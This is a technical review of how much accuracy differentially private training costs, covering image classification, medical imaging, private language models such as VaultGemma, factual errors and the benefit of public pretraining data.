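TP-TopK, the method in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, reaches 64.4% accuracy. This appears to be the best recent result at ε = 1 that uses no pretraining and protects both images and labels. The method uses only some of the gradient's coordinates, which reduces the effective d in the noise formula. An earlier method that picks coordinates at random reached 63.2%, so the new way of choosing them adds only about one percentage point.

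Methods that restrict what the model can learn do best under a strict privacy budget but fall behind as the budget loosens. Tramèr and Boneh's model reaches only about 71% accuracy without any privacy, so a larger ε can't help it much. Large networks have more room to improve and gain about 25 percentage points between ε = 1 and ε = 8.

Pretraining on computer-generated patterns does better still and needs no real photographs. Bao and Bindschaedler reached 72.5% at ε = 1 this way. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) also name this approach as the best on CIFAR-10 without public data. Its success suggests that much of the loss at ε = 1 comes from learning basic visual features, such as edges and textures, with noise added for privacy.

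The loss is larger on harder tasks such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. De and colleagues trained a 50-layer network from scratch at ε = 8, and it classified 32.4% of test images correctly. Such networks reach roughly 76% without privacy. The previous best private result was 6.9%, with weaker privacy (ε = 13.2).

### A result of 83% that protects only the images

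*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.6% at ε = 8. The same network reaches 92.4% without privacy. But the method protects only the images and treats the labels as public.

For each training image, the network outputs ten probabilities, one per class. The method replaces them with ten random ones slightly biased towards the originals, then computes the loss from these and the true label. It doesn't clip gradients or add noise to them. The noise affects ten numbers per image instead of millions of gradient coordinates, which helps explain the high accuracy.

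Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DP-SGD gives strictly stronger protection. They argue that labels are sometimes already public, for example when a health registry holds the diagnoses or lenders publish risk categories. But in many medical datasets, the label is the patient's diagnosis, which may be the most sensitive part of the record.

The privacy proof also appears to have a gap. It treats the gradient computation as post-processing of the noisy probabilities. But the gradient for a layer's weights is an error signal multiplied by that layer's inputs, which come from the private image. The computation therefore uses the original data again, so the post-processing rule doesn't cover it. Unless another argument fills this gap, the stated ε may not hold for the trained network, even for the images alone.

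### Medical images

Methods that work on CIFAR-10 don't always work on sensitive data. Mokhtari and colleagues tested them on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs that doctors graded for diabetic eye disease. The scores below are AUCs, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. None of these models used public data.

| Dataset and model | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
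|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, Wide-ResNet | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| CheXpert, hand-crafted features and a small network | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| EyePACS, Wide-ResNet | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| EyePACS, hand-crafted features and a small network | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |

On CheXpert, the better private model at ε = 1 is 9 points behind the better non-private one. The gap on EyePACS is about 6 points, but the models in the table learned little about eye disease even without noise. The best published non-private AUC on EyePACS is 95.1%, from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

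Loosening the privacy budget to ε = 8 recovers only 2 of the 10 points that the Wide-ResNet loses on CheXpert. Every model in the table made 20 passes through the data with batches of 1,024, and this set-up probably causes some of the remaining loss. At ε = 3, better normalisation, larger batches and other changes raised the score of the hand-crafted features on CheXpert from 79.2% to 82.2%, a bigger gain than going from ε = 3 to ε = 8 with the original settings.

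The same changes did not help consistently on EyePACS. Averaging gradients over altered copies of each image mostly lowered scores there. Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS, which has about a sixth as many training images. With the number of passes over the data fixed, larger batches left too few training steps on EyePACS.

The guarantee in these experiments covers a single image. CheXpert has about 3.5 X-rays per patient, so ε = 1 per image weakens to about ε = 3.5 for an average patient.

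*Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) reports that accuracy on a second chest X-ray dataset, ChestX-ray14, falls from 73.6% without privacy to 59.7% at ε = 8, a moderate budget. The paper's method raises accuracy to 64.3% by making the noise in different steps partly cancel. It uses public images to estimate which directions most affect the training loss.

Reported losses vary widely across the medical literature. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. The table gives some of the results, with ε in brackets.

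| Data | Score | No privacy | Stricter budget | Looser budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 89.7% | 84.0% (0.5) | 87.4% (7.9) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 99.7% | 92.0% (0.5) | 99.3% (8.0) |
| Speech disorders | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (0.9) | 95.3% (7.5) |
| MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (1) | 90.0% (10) |
| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43.0% (3) | 61.2% (10) |

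The models in the first three rows, which come from studies by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, were pretrained. According to the review, private X-ray models trained from scratch failed to learn useful features, while pretrained ones stayed accurate. A hospital with no pretrained model would therefore lose more accuracy than the drop from 89.7% to 84.0%.

Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the larger losses on skin photographs, tissue slides and speech to smaller datasets, more varied inputs and harder tasks. Dataset size is a plausible cause, since in theory the loss grows as the number of records falls, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate its effect. Some of the figures are also erratic. In one study of lung tissue, accuracy was 82% without privacy, 81% at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10. A higher ε requires less noise, so something other than privacy must explain the drop from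 81% to 78%.

The loss can almost disappear when researchers test a model on patients from other hospitals. In another study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, chest X-ray models had AUCs of 68% to 90% on outside data without privacy, and 67% to 89% at ε of about 1. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the noise reduces overfitting. Private training may also miss patterns in one hospital's equipment or patients that would help only on that hospital's images. If so, tests on held-out data from the same hospital make the loss in performance look larger than it would be in practice, though this evidence covers only chest X-rays.

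### A lower bound on the noise

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, argue that DP-SGD can't combine strong privacy with high accuracy. Their theorem covers a single pass through shuffled data, divided into M batches with one update each. It proves that at least one of the following must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

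Here κ (kappa) measures leakage as the largest distance between the error rates of the best possible attack and those of random guessing. It ranges from 0 for perfect privacy to about 0.71 for no privacy. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold for σ is 0.29.

The proof constructs an attack in which the attacker sees every update, knows every gradient except the target's, and subtracts the known gradients. Each update then contains only noise, except that one of the 390 also contains the target's gradient if the target is in the data. After rescaling, the attacker has 390 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one of which may have shifted up by 1/σ. The largest of M such numbers is usually below √(2 ln M), which is 3.45 here. If σ is below the threshold, the shift is larger than this bound, so the attacker can check whether any number exceeds 1/σ. When the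 target is in the data, this test detects them at least half the time, and when they are not, it raises a false alarm less than 12% of the time.

A similar result holds when each batch is a fresh random sample, but the leakage bound is about 63% as large. Ertan and van Dijk add that most DP-SGD software shuffles the data but reports the ε for random sampling. Shuffling can leak more, so some published values of ε are probably too low.

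The noise threshold hardly falls as datasets grow. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for ImageNet and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion images. The threshold is far below the noise that a strict privacy budget requires, so anyone training with such a budget already meets the theorem's condition by a wide margin. At the threshold on CIFAR-10, the exact calculation gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and 219 after 25. In the example from Abadi and colleagues with ε = 1.26, each batch held 1% of the data, so the threshold would be 0.33, and the run used σ = 4.

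The theorem also limits σ rather than accuracy, which depends on σ√d/B. Ertan and van Dijk trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, with σ set exactly at the threshold. These are their CIFAR-10 results after 25 passes through shuffled data.

| Batch size | σ | Noise relative to C | Without noise or clipping | With both | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 7.6 | 82.2% | 43.4% | 38.8 |
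| 512 | 0.33 | 2.2 | 79.5% | 61.9% | 17.6 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 54.5% | 48.3% | 6.2 |

Larger batches mean fewer updates per pass, so the threshold rises, but the batch size B grows much faster than the noise multiplier σ. The noise relative to the clipping norm C therefore falls to about a twentieth of its earlier level, and the accuracy loss falls from 39 points to 6. With batches of 4,096, the main problem is that 25 passes give only 300 updates, which is too few even without privacy.

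The experiments probably overstate the loss at any given batch size, because the learning rate and other optimiser settings came from training without noise. They also introduce clipping and noise together, so they can't show how much each reduces accuracy. Some results are also unstable. A text classifier trained with batches of 128 was 75% accurate after one pass through the data, 54% after ten and 83% after 25.

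De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 with batches of 16,384. At that batch size, each pass has only three updates and the threshold is 0.67. For a network of 11 million parameters, noise at that level would be about 0.14 times the clipping norm. The theorem rules out very low noise multipliers, but it still allows accurate private models when developers can use large batches and many passes.

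## How much do private language models lose?

VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025, is the most capable open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It performs at about the level of GPT-2, a non-private model from 2019, and gets more facts wrong than other models in its family. Even that level required batches of half a million text sequences. Google chose this set-up using scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size, training data and the computing power used to train it.

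### Scaling laws for private training

Training a language model takes about

C = 6 · M · B · S · T

arithmetic operations (FLOPs), where M is the number of parameters, B the number of sequences in a batch, S the number of tokens in a sequence and T the number of steps. With C fixed, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. Without privacy, the usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues worked out how the best split changes under DP-SGD.

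Their method relies on the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, which measures the noise left after averaging over a batch. They assume that the batch size, the privacy budget ε and the number of people in the data affect learning almost entirely through this ratio. That let them train models at a range of ratios and calculate afterwards which privacy budgets and datasets each ratio corresponds to.

1. Train BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Use batches of 1,024 for 128,000 steps, with 18 noise levels, a run without noise and several learning rates.
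2. Record the loss every 100 steps. Smooth the results so that loss never rises with more steps or falls with more noise.
3. Extend each curve past 128,000 steps by fitting L = E + A/T^α, where E is the loss that endless training would approach.
4. Interpolate between the measurements to get a predicted loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio.
5. For a given compute budget, ε and number of people, list the possible combinations of model size, batch size and steps. Calculate the noise-batch ratio for each and pick the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

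The best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. At 10^22 FLOPs, it has about 10^8 parameters instead of 10^10. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private run uses 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter.

Small models do better under privacy because compute is often better used to enlarge the batch than the model. Without noise, enlarging a batch beyond a certain size does little for learning, but with noise it keeps lowering the noise-batch ratio. In one comparison with 10^19 FLOPs and 10 million people, a 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, close to the non-private recommendation, did very badly at most privacy budgets.

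Larger batches eventually stop helping too. For N people and T steps, the returns diminish once the batch size B reaches roughly N√(ε/T), because beyond that point each person's text appears in so many batches that σ has to rise almost as fast as B. With 10 million people, ε = 1 and 9,600 steps, the formula gives a batch size of about 100,000, close to the 78,000 that McKenna and colleagues found to be best.

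Because of this, extra compute stops helping beyond a certain point. The table shows that point and the loss there. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and here it measures the model's uncertainty about a masked token.

| People | ε | Useful compute (FLOPs) | Best model size (parameters) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 4.6 million | 7.28 | 1,450 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 4.6 million | 6.65 | 770 |
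| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10^17 | 4.6 million | 5.89 | 360 |
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10^18 | 19 million | 4.62 | 100 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 17 million | 3.73 | 42 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 49 million | 2.81 | 17 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 130 million | 2.26 | 9.6 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 330 million | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10^22 | 330 million | 1.36 | 3.9 |
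| 1 billion | 4 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 330 million | 1.23 | 3.4 |

The number of people matters at least as much as ε. Training on data from ten times as many people lowers the loss about as much as raising ε sixteenfold. For example, the loss is 2.81 with 10 million people at ε = 4 and 2.82 with 1 million people at ε = 64. A strict privacy budget raises the loss only slightly with a billion people, but with 100,000 the model learns almost nothing at either budget in the table, regardless of compute.

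These figures are predictions. The largest training run used about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, so the bottom half of the table is extrapolated. The smallest models in the table are also the smallest that McKenna and colleagues trained, so the true optimum in those rows may be smaller still. Their main assumption also isn't quite right, because at the same noise-batch ratio, a small model reached a loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. Batches of 512 and above gave similar results. They ruled out several explanations for the discrepancy but didn't find the cause.

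### VaultGemma

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions on a larger model of a different kind, which has 1 billion parameters and generates text one token at a time. Google refitted the scaling laws with more careful tuning of the learning rate, then trained the model for 100,000 steps on the 13 trillion tokens it had assembled for an earlier model, Gemma 2. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

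The guarantee is ε = 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10^-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The noise multiplier was 0.614 and the average batch held 517,989 sequences. By the formula from the previous section, the length of the noise relative to the clipping norm was

σ√d / B = 0.614 × √10^9 / 517,989 ≈ 0.04

With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, it would have been about 19. A smaller batch would allow a somewhat lower σ at the same ε, but the noise would still be many times the clipping norm. Google also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens so it could include more of them in each batch.

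The batches made training take a lot of compute for a model of this size. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOPs. The same compute could train a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Comparing VaultGemma with other small models therefore leaves out much of what the model lost to privacy.

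The technical report compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model of similar size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. The scores are percentages. The second column gives the approximate score for guessing or, on BoolQ, for always answering "yes".

| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
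| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | – | 49.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 62 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| ARC-C (harder science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no options given) | 0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 1B on every benchmark. On HellaSwag, it scores 14 points above guessing, compared with 36 for Gemma 3 1B. On BoolQ and ARC-C, it scores barely above guessing. The largest relative loss is on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall facts without a list of options. VaultGemma beats GPT-2 on three benchmarks and loses on three, though GPT-2's ARC-C score looks doubtful because it is higher than even Gemma 3 1B's.

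Sinha and McKenna (2025) concluded in *VaultGemma*, which announced the model, that private training now yields models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is a fair summary of the scores, but neither the comparison with Gemma 3 1B nor the one with GPT-2 isolates the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 1B has a newer design than VaultGemma and different training data. GPT-2 has 50% more parameters than VaultGemma but trained on far less text, and its training data excluded Wikipedia, which probably lowered its TriviaQA score. If VaultGemma had trained on as little text as GPT-2 did, it would almost certainly have done worse. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that no exactly matched non-private model exists.

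The ε = 2 guarantee also applies only to a single training sequence. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record, so the guarantee for a sequence that appears seven times weakens to about ε = 14. It is weaker too for a long document that spans several sequences, or for a person who appears in many documents. In practice, the model seems to have memorised very little. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training excerpts, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model did so for some excerpts.

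No larger private model appears to have replaced VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still used it as the example of private training at production scale. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent private models trained from scratch, but these had only 30 million parameters and trained on about 586,000 sequences. Their best loss at ε = 8 was 6.33 (a perplexity of about 560), compared with 4.10 (a perplexity of about 60) for a model of the same size trained without privacy.

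Their experiments support the advice about batch size. The best batch size grew from 32–64 sequences without privacy to 1,024–4,096 with it. Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, helped much less. The best and worst optimisers differed in loss by 0.9 without privacy and 0.25 with it. Each language-modelling result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences between optimisers may be due to chance.

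### Factual errors

Multiple-choice benchmarks are a poor measure of what a model makes up when it writes freely. To test this, Ramesh and colleagues asked models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles and scored the results with FactScore. To compute the score, a language model splits the generated text into short claims. The score is the percentage that a language model judges to be supported by the real article.

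They first fine-tuned GPT-J, a non-private model with 6 billion parameters. Its training data end in 2020, so they could choose articles it had not been trained on. They used 124 articles about AI and 231 about science, mixed with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles. In the private runs, the privacy guarantee covered sequences of 512 tokens.

| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
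| Original model | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned on other Wikipedia articles only | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, no privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |

The drop from the non-private version is modest, at 2.5 to 6 points, but large relative to the gain from fine-tuning. On the AI articles, non-private fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points over the original model. Private fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 points at ε = 16 and left it slightly below the original at ε = 8. Both budgets are well above 1, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a strict budget.

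The private runs also used batches of 4,096 and 20 passes through the data, while the non-private run used batches of 8 and 15 passes. Using different settings is a reasonable way to get good results from each, but it means that noise and clipping may not explain the whole gap. On the AI articles, the difference at ε = 16 was statistically significant when Ramesh and colleagues counted every generated article separately, but not when they compared only the worst article on each topic (p = 0.08).

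Human judges found a larger difference between the models than the automatic score showed. Five computer science students checked claims from articles on 30 AI topics. Where both models had FactScores of at least 50, the students judged 51% of the non-private model's claims to be true, compared with 43% for the private model at ε = 16. The real article supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The students often disagreed with the automatic checker about whether a claim had support, so FactScore is better for comparing models than for measuring how often they are wrong.

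The private models also made some of the same false claims. Asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses AI to develop algorithms, the versions at ε = 8 and ε = 16 both described a video game, with details such as its two types of enemies. The non-private version was also wrong but closer, describing a model for generating molecular structures. Perplexity would not have revealed the problem, because the private models often had lower average perplexity despite their lower FactScores.

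Private fine-tuning doesn't seem to damage older knowledge. On Wikipedia articles from GPT-J's original training data, the private and non-private versions scored similarly. The errors on new topics therefore probably come from failing to learn the new articles.

VaultGemma was trained with noise from the start, and it lost more accuracy. These are the average FactScores on the same AI and science articles and on 250 randomly chosen older ones.

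| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |
| VaultGemma | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |

VaultGemma's lead over GPT-2 is almost two-thirds as large as Gemma 3's on the AI articles, but it has almost no lead on the science articles. GPT-2 can't have seen these articles because they date from after its release, while VaultGemma's training data probably included them. GPT-2's score of 39.1 therefore reflects how many claims a model can get right from general knowledge, and VaultGemma seems to have learned little from the science articles.

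Gemma 2 is the most informative comparison for VaultGemma because it was trained on the same mixture of data. It scores 6 to 11 points higher, but it also has twice as many parameters, which would improve its recall of facts even if privacy made no difference. Gemma 3 1B is closer to VaultGemma in size and outscores it by 5 to 11 points.

### Why private models might make things up

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that DP makes false statements more likely by flattening the model's predictions, which moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. Failing to learn a fact doesn't always lead to a false statement, because the model could write something vague instead.

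They illustrated this with a model that only counts which word follows which. It could produce 25,000 statements linking a person, a food and a place. Of these, 2,000 were true, and the model trained on a sample of 200. They added Laplace noise to the counts and set negative results to zero. Word pairs that had never occurred together then often received positive counts, so the model began to produce them. The share of false statements rose as the noise increased.

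GPT-J showed a similar pattern. With a smaller ε, its predictions spread out, so it took more tokens to cover 90% of the probability. On articles from its original training data, the predictions flattened but the ranking of the tokens stayed much the same, and accuracy hardly changed. On new articles, the ranking changed too, and errors increased. A user can sharpen flat predictions by lowering the sampling temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, but that doesn't help if the most likely token is wrong.

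The evidence doesn't establish that flattening causes the errors. A model that has learned less about a topic will be less certain about it, so weak learning could cause both the flat predictions and the false statements. It would be useful to compare the private model with a non-private one whose training was stopped early, at the same loss.

### How often must a fact appear?

DP limits how much a model can learn from any one record, but the model can still learn facts that many records share. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, VaultGemma responds essentially as if it had never been trained on that sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

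The definition of DP gives a minimum number of appearances, because removing k records changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^(kε). Suppose that a model would give the right answer with probability p if it had never seen the fact. To give that answer at least half the time, it needs

k ≥ ln(1/(2p)) / ε

records that contain the fact. If there are 30 equally plausible answers, this is 3 records at ε = 1 and 28 at ε = 0.1. If the chance of a lucky guess is one in a million, it is 7 sequences at VaultGemma's ε of 2. The slack δ is too small to change these numbers noticeably.

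DP-SGD can need far more repetitions than this minimum. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. They counted a group of facts as learned if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 0.5.

Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times over the whole run. A GPT-2 that started from random weights did worse. It needed 30 appearances per pass at ε = 1,311, a budget that offers no meaningful protection, and learned none of the facts at the stricter budgets.

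The guarantee itself did not prevent this learning. At ε = 13, the formula would allow the model to learn one of these facts from a single record. The more likely cause is the amount of noise. The facts amount to only about 580 sentences per pass, and the batches held 64. If the model was the standard small GPT-2, it had about 85 million trainable parameters. At ε = 13, where σ was 0.7, the noise was then about 100 times as long as the clipping norm:

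0.7 × √(8.5 × 10^7) / 64 ≈ 100

The ratio for VaultGemma was 0.04. The experiment shows that private training on a tiny dataset with small batches can fail to teach even very common facts. Its results can't be used to estimate how many repetitions a model like VaultGemma would need, and it tested only five facts at each frequency.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran a similar test with a larger dataset in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models on about 83,000 examples, including email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model could reproduce the rest. The table shows how many times an address or number had to appear before a model could reproduce at least half of those tested.

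| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma | Never | Never | Never |

With DP-SGD, none of the models reproduced a single address or number, even those repeated 50 times. Clipping alone slowed learning in two of the models, so noise isn't the only reason private models miss repeated details. Even with ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma never reproduced half of the details. Its private pretraining may have made it less prone to memorising, or it may be a weaker model.

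For email addresses, this is the desired result. But DP-SGD can't distinguish a private phone number from a useful fact that appears equally often, such as the correct dose of a rare drug. The formal guarantee doesn't explain the result for the most frequent addresses, because ε = 5 per record weakens to ε = 250 for 50 copies. As in the GPT-2 experiment, training limited learning more than the guarantee required. Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 and the same learning rate in all three conditions, which suits a controlled comparison but probably not private training. Larger batches might let a model learn facts from fewer repetitions at the same ε.

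## Does public data remove the loss?

Public data removes most of the loss when it resembles the private data. Data counts as public here if developers use it without a privacy guarantee, usually to pretrain a model that they then fine-tune on private data with DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the best networks pretrained on public photographs lose about half a point of accuracy to privacy. The loss is larger on medical images, which look unlike most pictures on the web, and can still exceed ten points on retinal photographs.

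### Why pretraining helps

Under DP-SGD, a network with random weights has to learn basic visual features from noisy gradients before it can learn its task. A pretrained network already has these features. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, found that at low learning rates, training converges at about the same speed with noise as without it. Good features speed up training at these low rates, so the model learns more before the privacy budget runs out. A model that needs a quarter of the steps can also train with about half the noise at the same ε.

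*Do You Really Need Public Data?* (Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich, 2025) summarises another explanation, by Ganesh and colleagues, which divides training into two phases. The model first finds a good region of parameter values, then settles on the best point within it. Public data is enough for the first phase, so the whole privacy budget can go to the second.

Pretraining also lets developers update only part of the network. Suppose a network has 11 million parameters, and its last layer, which turns 512 features into scores for ten classes, has about 5,100 of them. By the formula σ√d/B, training only that layer makes the noise vector about 46 times shorter relative to the clipping norm.

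Reducing the total noise by training fewer parameters doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found that methods that update few parameters did not necessarily beat updating all of them, and that larger pretrained models did better than smaller ones when trained with differential privacy.

### Everyday images and text

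Tramèr and Boneh gave an early sign of how much public data could help. Their model used features learned from unlabeled ImageNet photographs and reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. They also found that deep networks trained from scratch, without public data, needed about ten times as many private images to beat hand-crafted features.

Li and colleagues got good results on text at ε = 3 and ε = 8. On one task, turning table entries into sentences, GPT-2 reached a BLEU score (overlap with human-written sentences, out of 100) of about 62 at ε = 3, compared with 65 for an older non-private system. Much of the earlier failure on text came from using the small batches and low learning rates that suit non-private fine-tuning. Making the private task resemble the pretraining also helped. A model that had learned to fill in missing words classified film reviews 3 to 5 points better when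 it filled in "awesome" or "terrible" than when it trained a new output layer. Yu and colleagues also got strong results from privately fine-tuning large language models at around the same time.

For images, De and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 from 56.8% to 94.7% by pretraining on ImageNet. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) then improved the results on ImageNet itself. Both groups pretrained their ImageNet models on JFT, Google's own collection of 4 billion labelled web images.

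| Private task | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same pretrained model, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, De and colleagues | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100, De and colleagues | ImageNet | 70.3% | 81.8% | – |
| ImageNet, De and colleagues | JFT | 84.4% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet, Berrada and colleagues | JFT | 86.8% | 88.5% | 89.9% |

De and colleagues also reached 83.8% on ImageNet at ε = 0.5. A strict privacy budget lowers accuracy more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, probably because CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class. The current loss on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the table suggests. In the seed experiment by Bao and Bindschaedler, it was about half a point at ε = 1.

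### Do the benchmarks resemble the pretraining data?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that results like these exaggerate the value of public data. ImageNet contains every class in CIFAR-10, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned what cats and aeroplanes look like. Private fine-tuning then mostly adapts it to smaller pictures. The JFT experiments use JFT, which belongs to Google, as the "public" dataset and treat ImageNet as "private", although any researcher can download it.

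Private data may add little to a model trained on public data. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million web images, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without training on any of them. Its privacy for CIFAR-10 is therefore perfect (ε = 0), and its accuracy is higher than De and colleagues got at ε = 1.

Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data represent sensitive tasks well, and a little private fine-tuning is enough. In "Privacyland", sensitive data are unlike anything on the web, and pretraining helps much less. Researchers can't determine which world they are in from benchmarks made of web photographs.

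Berrada and colleagues provided the main evidence for Transfermania. They pretrained a network on 14 million everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays. On CheXpert, its AUC was 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8, compared with 90.0% for the same network without privacy and 93.0% for the best published non-private result. On MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection, its AUC was 76.4% at ε = 1, 79.5% at ε = 8 and 81.1% without privacy, compared with a published best of 84.0%. Privacy at ε = 1 therefore lowered the pretrained network's AUC by 3.7 points on CheXpert and 4.7 on MIMIC-CXR. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence for Transfermania but point out that the experiment didn't include a private model trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how much the pretraining helped.

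Mokhtari and colleagues, including Tramèr and Kamath, later ran that comparison on CheXpert and the EyePACS retinal photographs. The table gives AUCs for the best model without public data at ε = 1 and for two kinds of pretraining. LAION-2B is a set of about 2 billion captioned web images.

| Private data | Public data | Part trained privately | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
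| Chest X-rays | None | Small network on hand-crafted features | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Chest X-rays | ImageNet | Whole network | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Chest X-rays | LAION-2B | Small network on pretrained features | 80.6% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Retinas | None | Small network on hand-crafted features | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Retinas | ImageNet | Whole network | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Retinas | LAION-2B | Small network on pretrained features | 65.5% | 72.3% | 73.4% |

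At ε = 1, the better kind of pretraining adds only 2 points on X-rays and 6 on retinal images, compared with 38 on CIFAR-10. On retinal images, privacy still lowers the score of the network pretrained on ImageNet by 14 points, and that network is 26 points behind the best published non-private model.

A stricter privacy budget makes pretraining more useful on CIFAR-10 but less useful on retinas. On CIFAR-10, pretraining adds 15 points at ε = 8 and far more at ε = 1. On retinas, it adds 13 points at ε = 8 but only 6 at ε = 1. This is probably because the pretrained features don't suit retinas, so the network has to relearn many of them from private data, which a strict budget doesn't allow. Without fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model was no better than guessing on retinas. Poorly suited features probably also explain why training only the last layer fails. On X-rays at ε = 1, an ImageNet network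 with a privately trained last layer scored 75.0%, worse than hand-crafted features with no public data.

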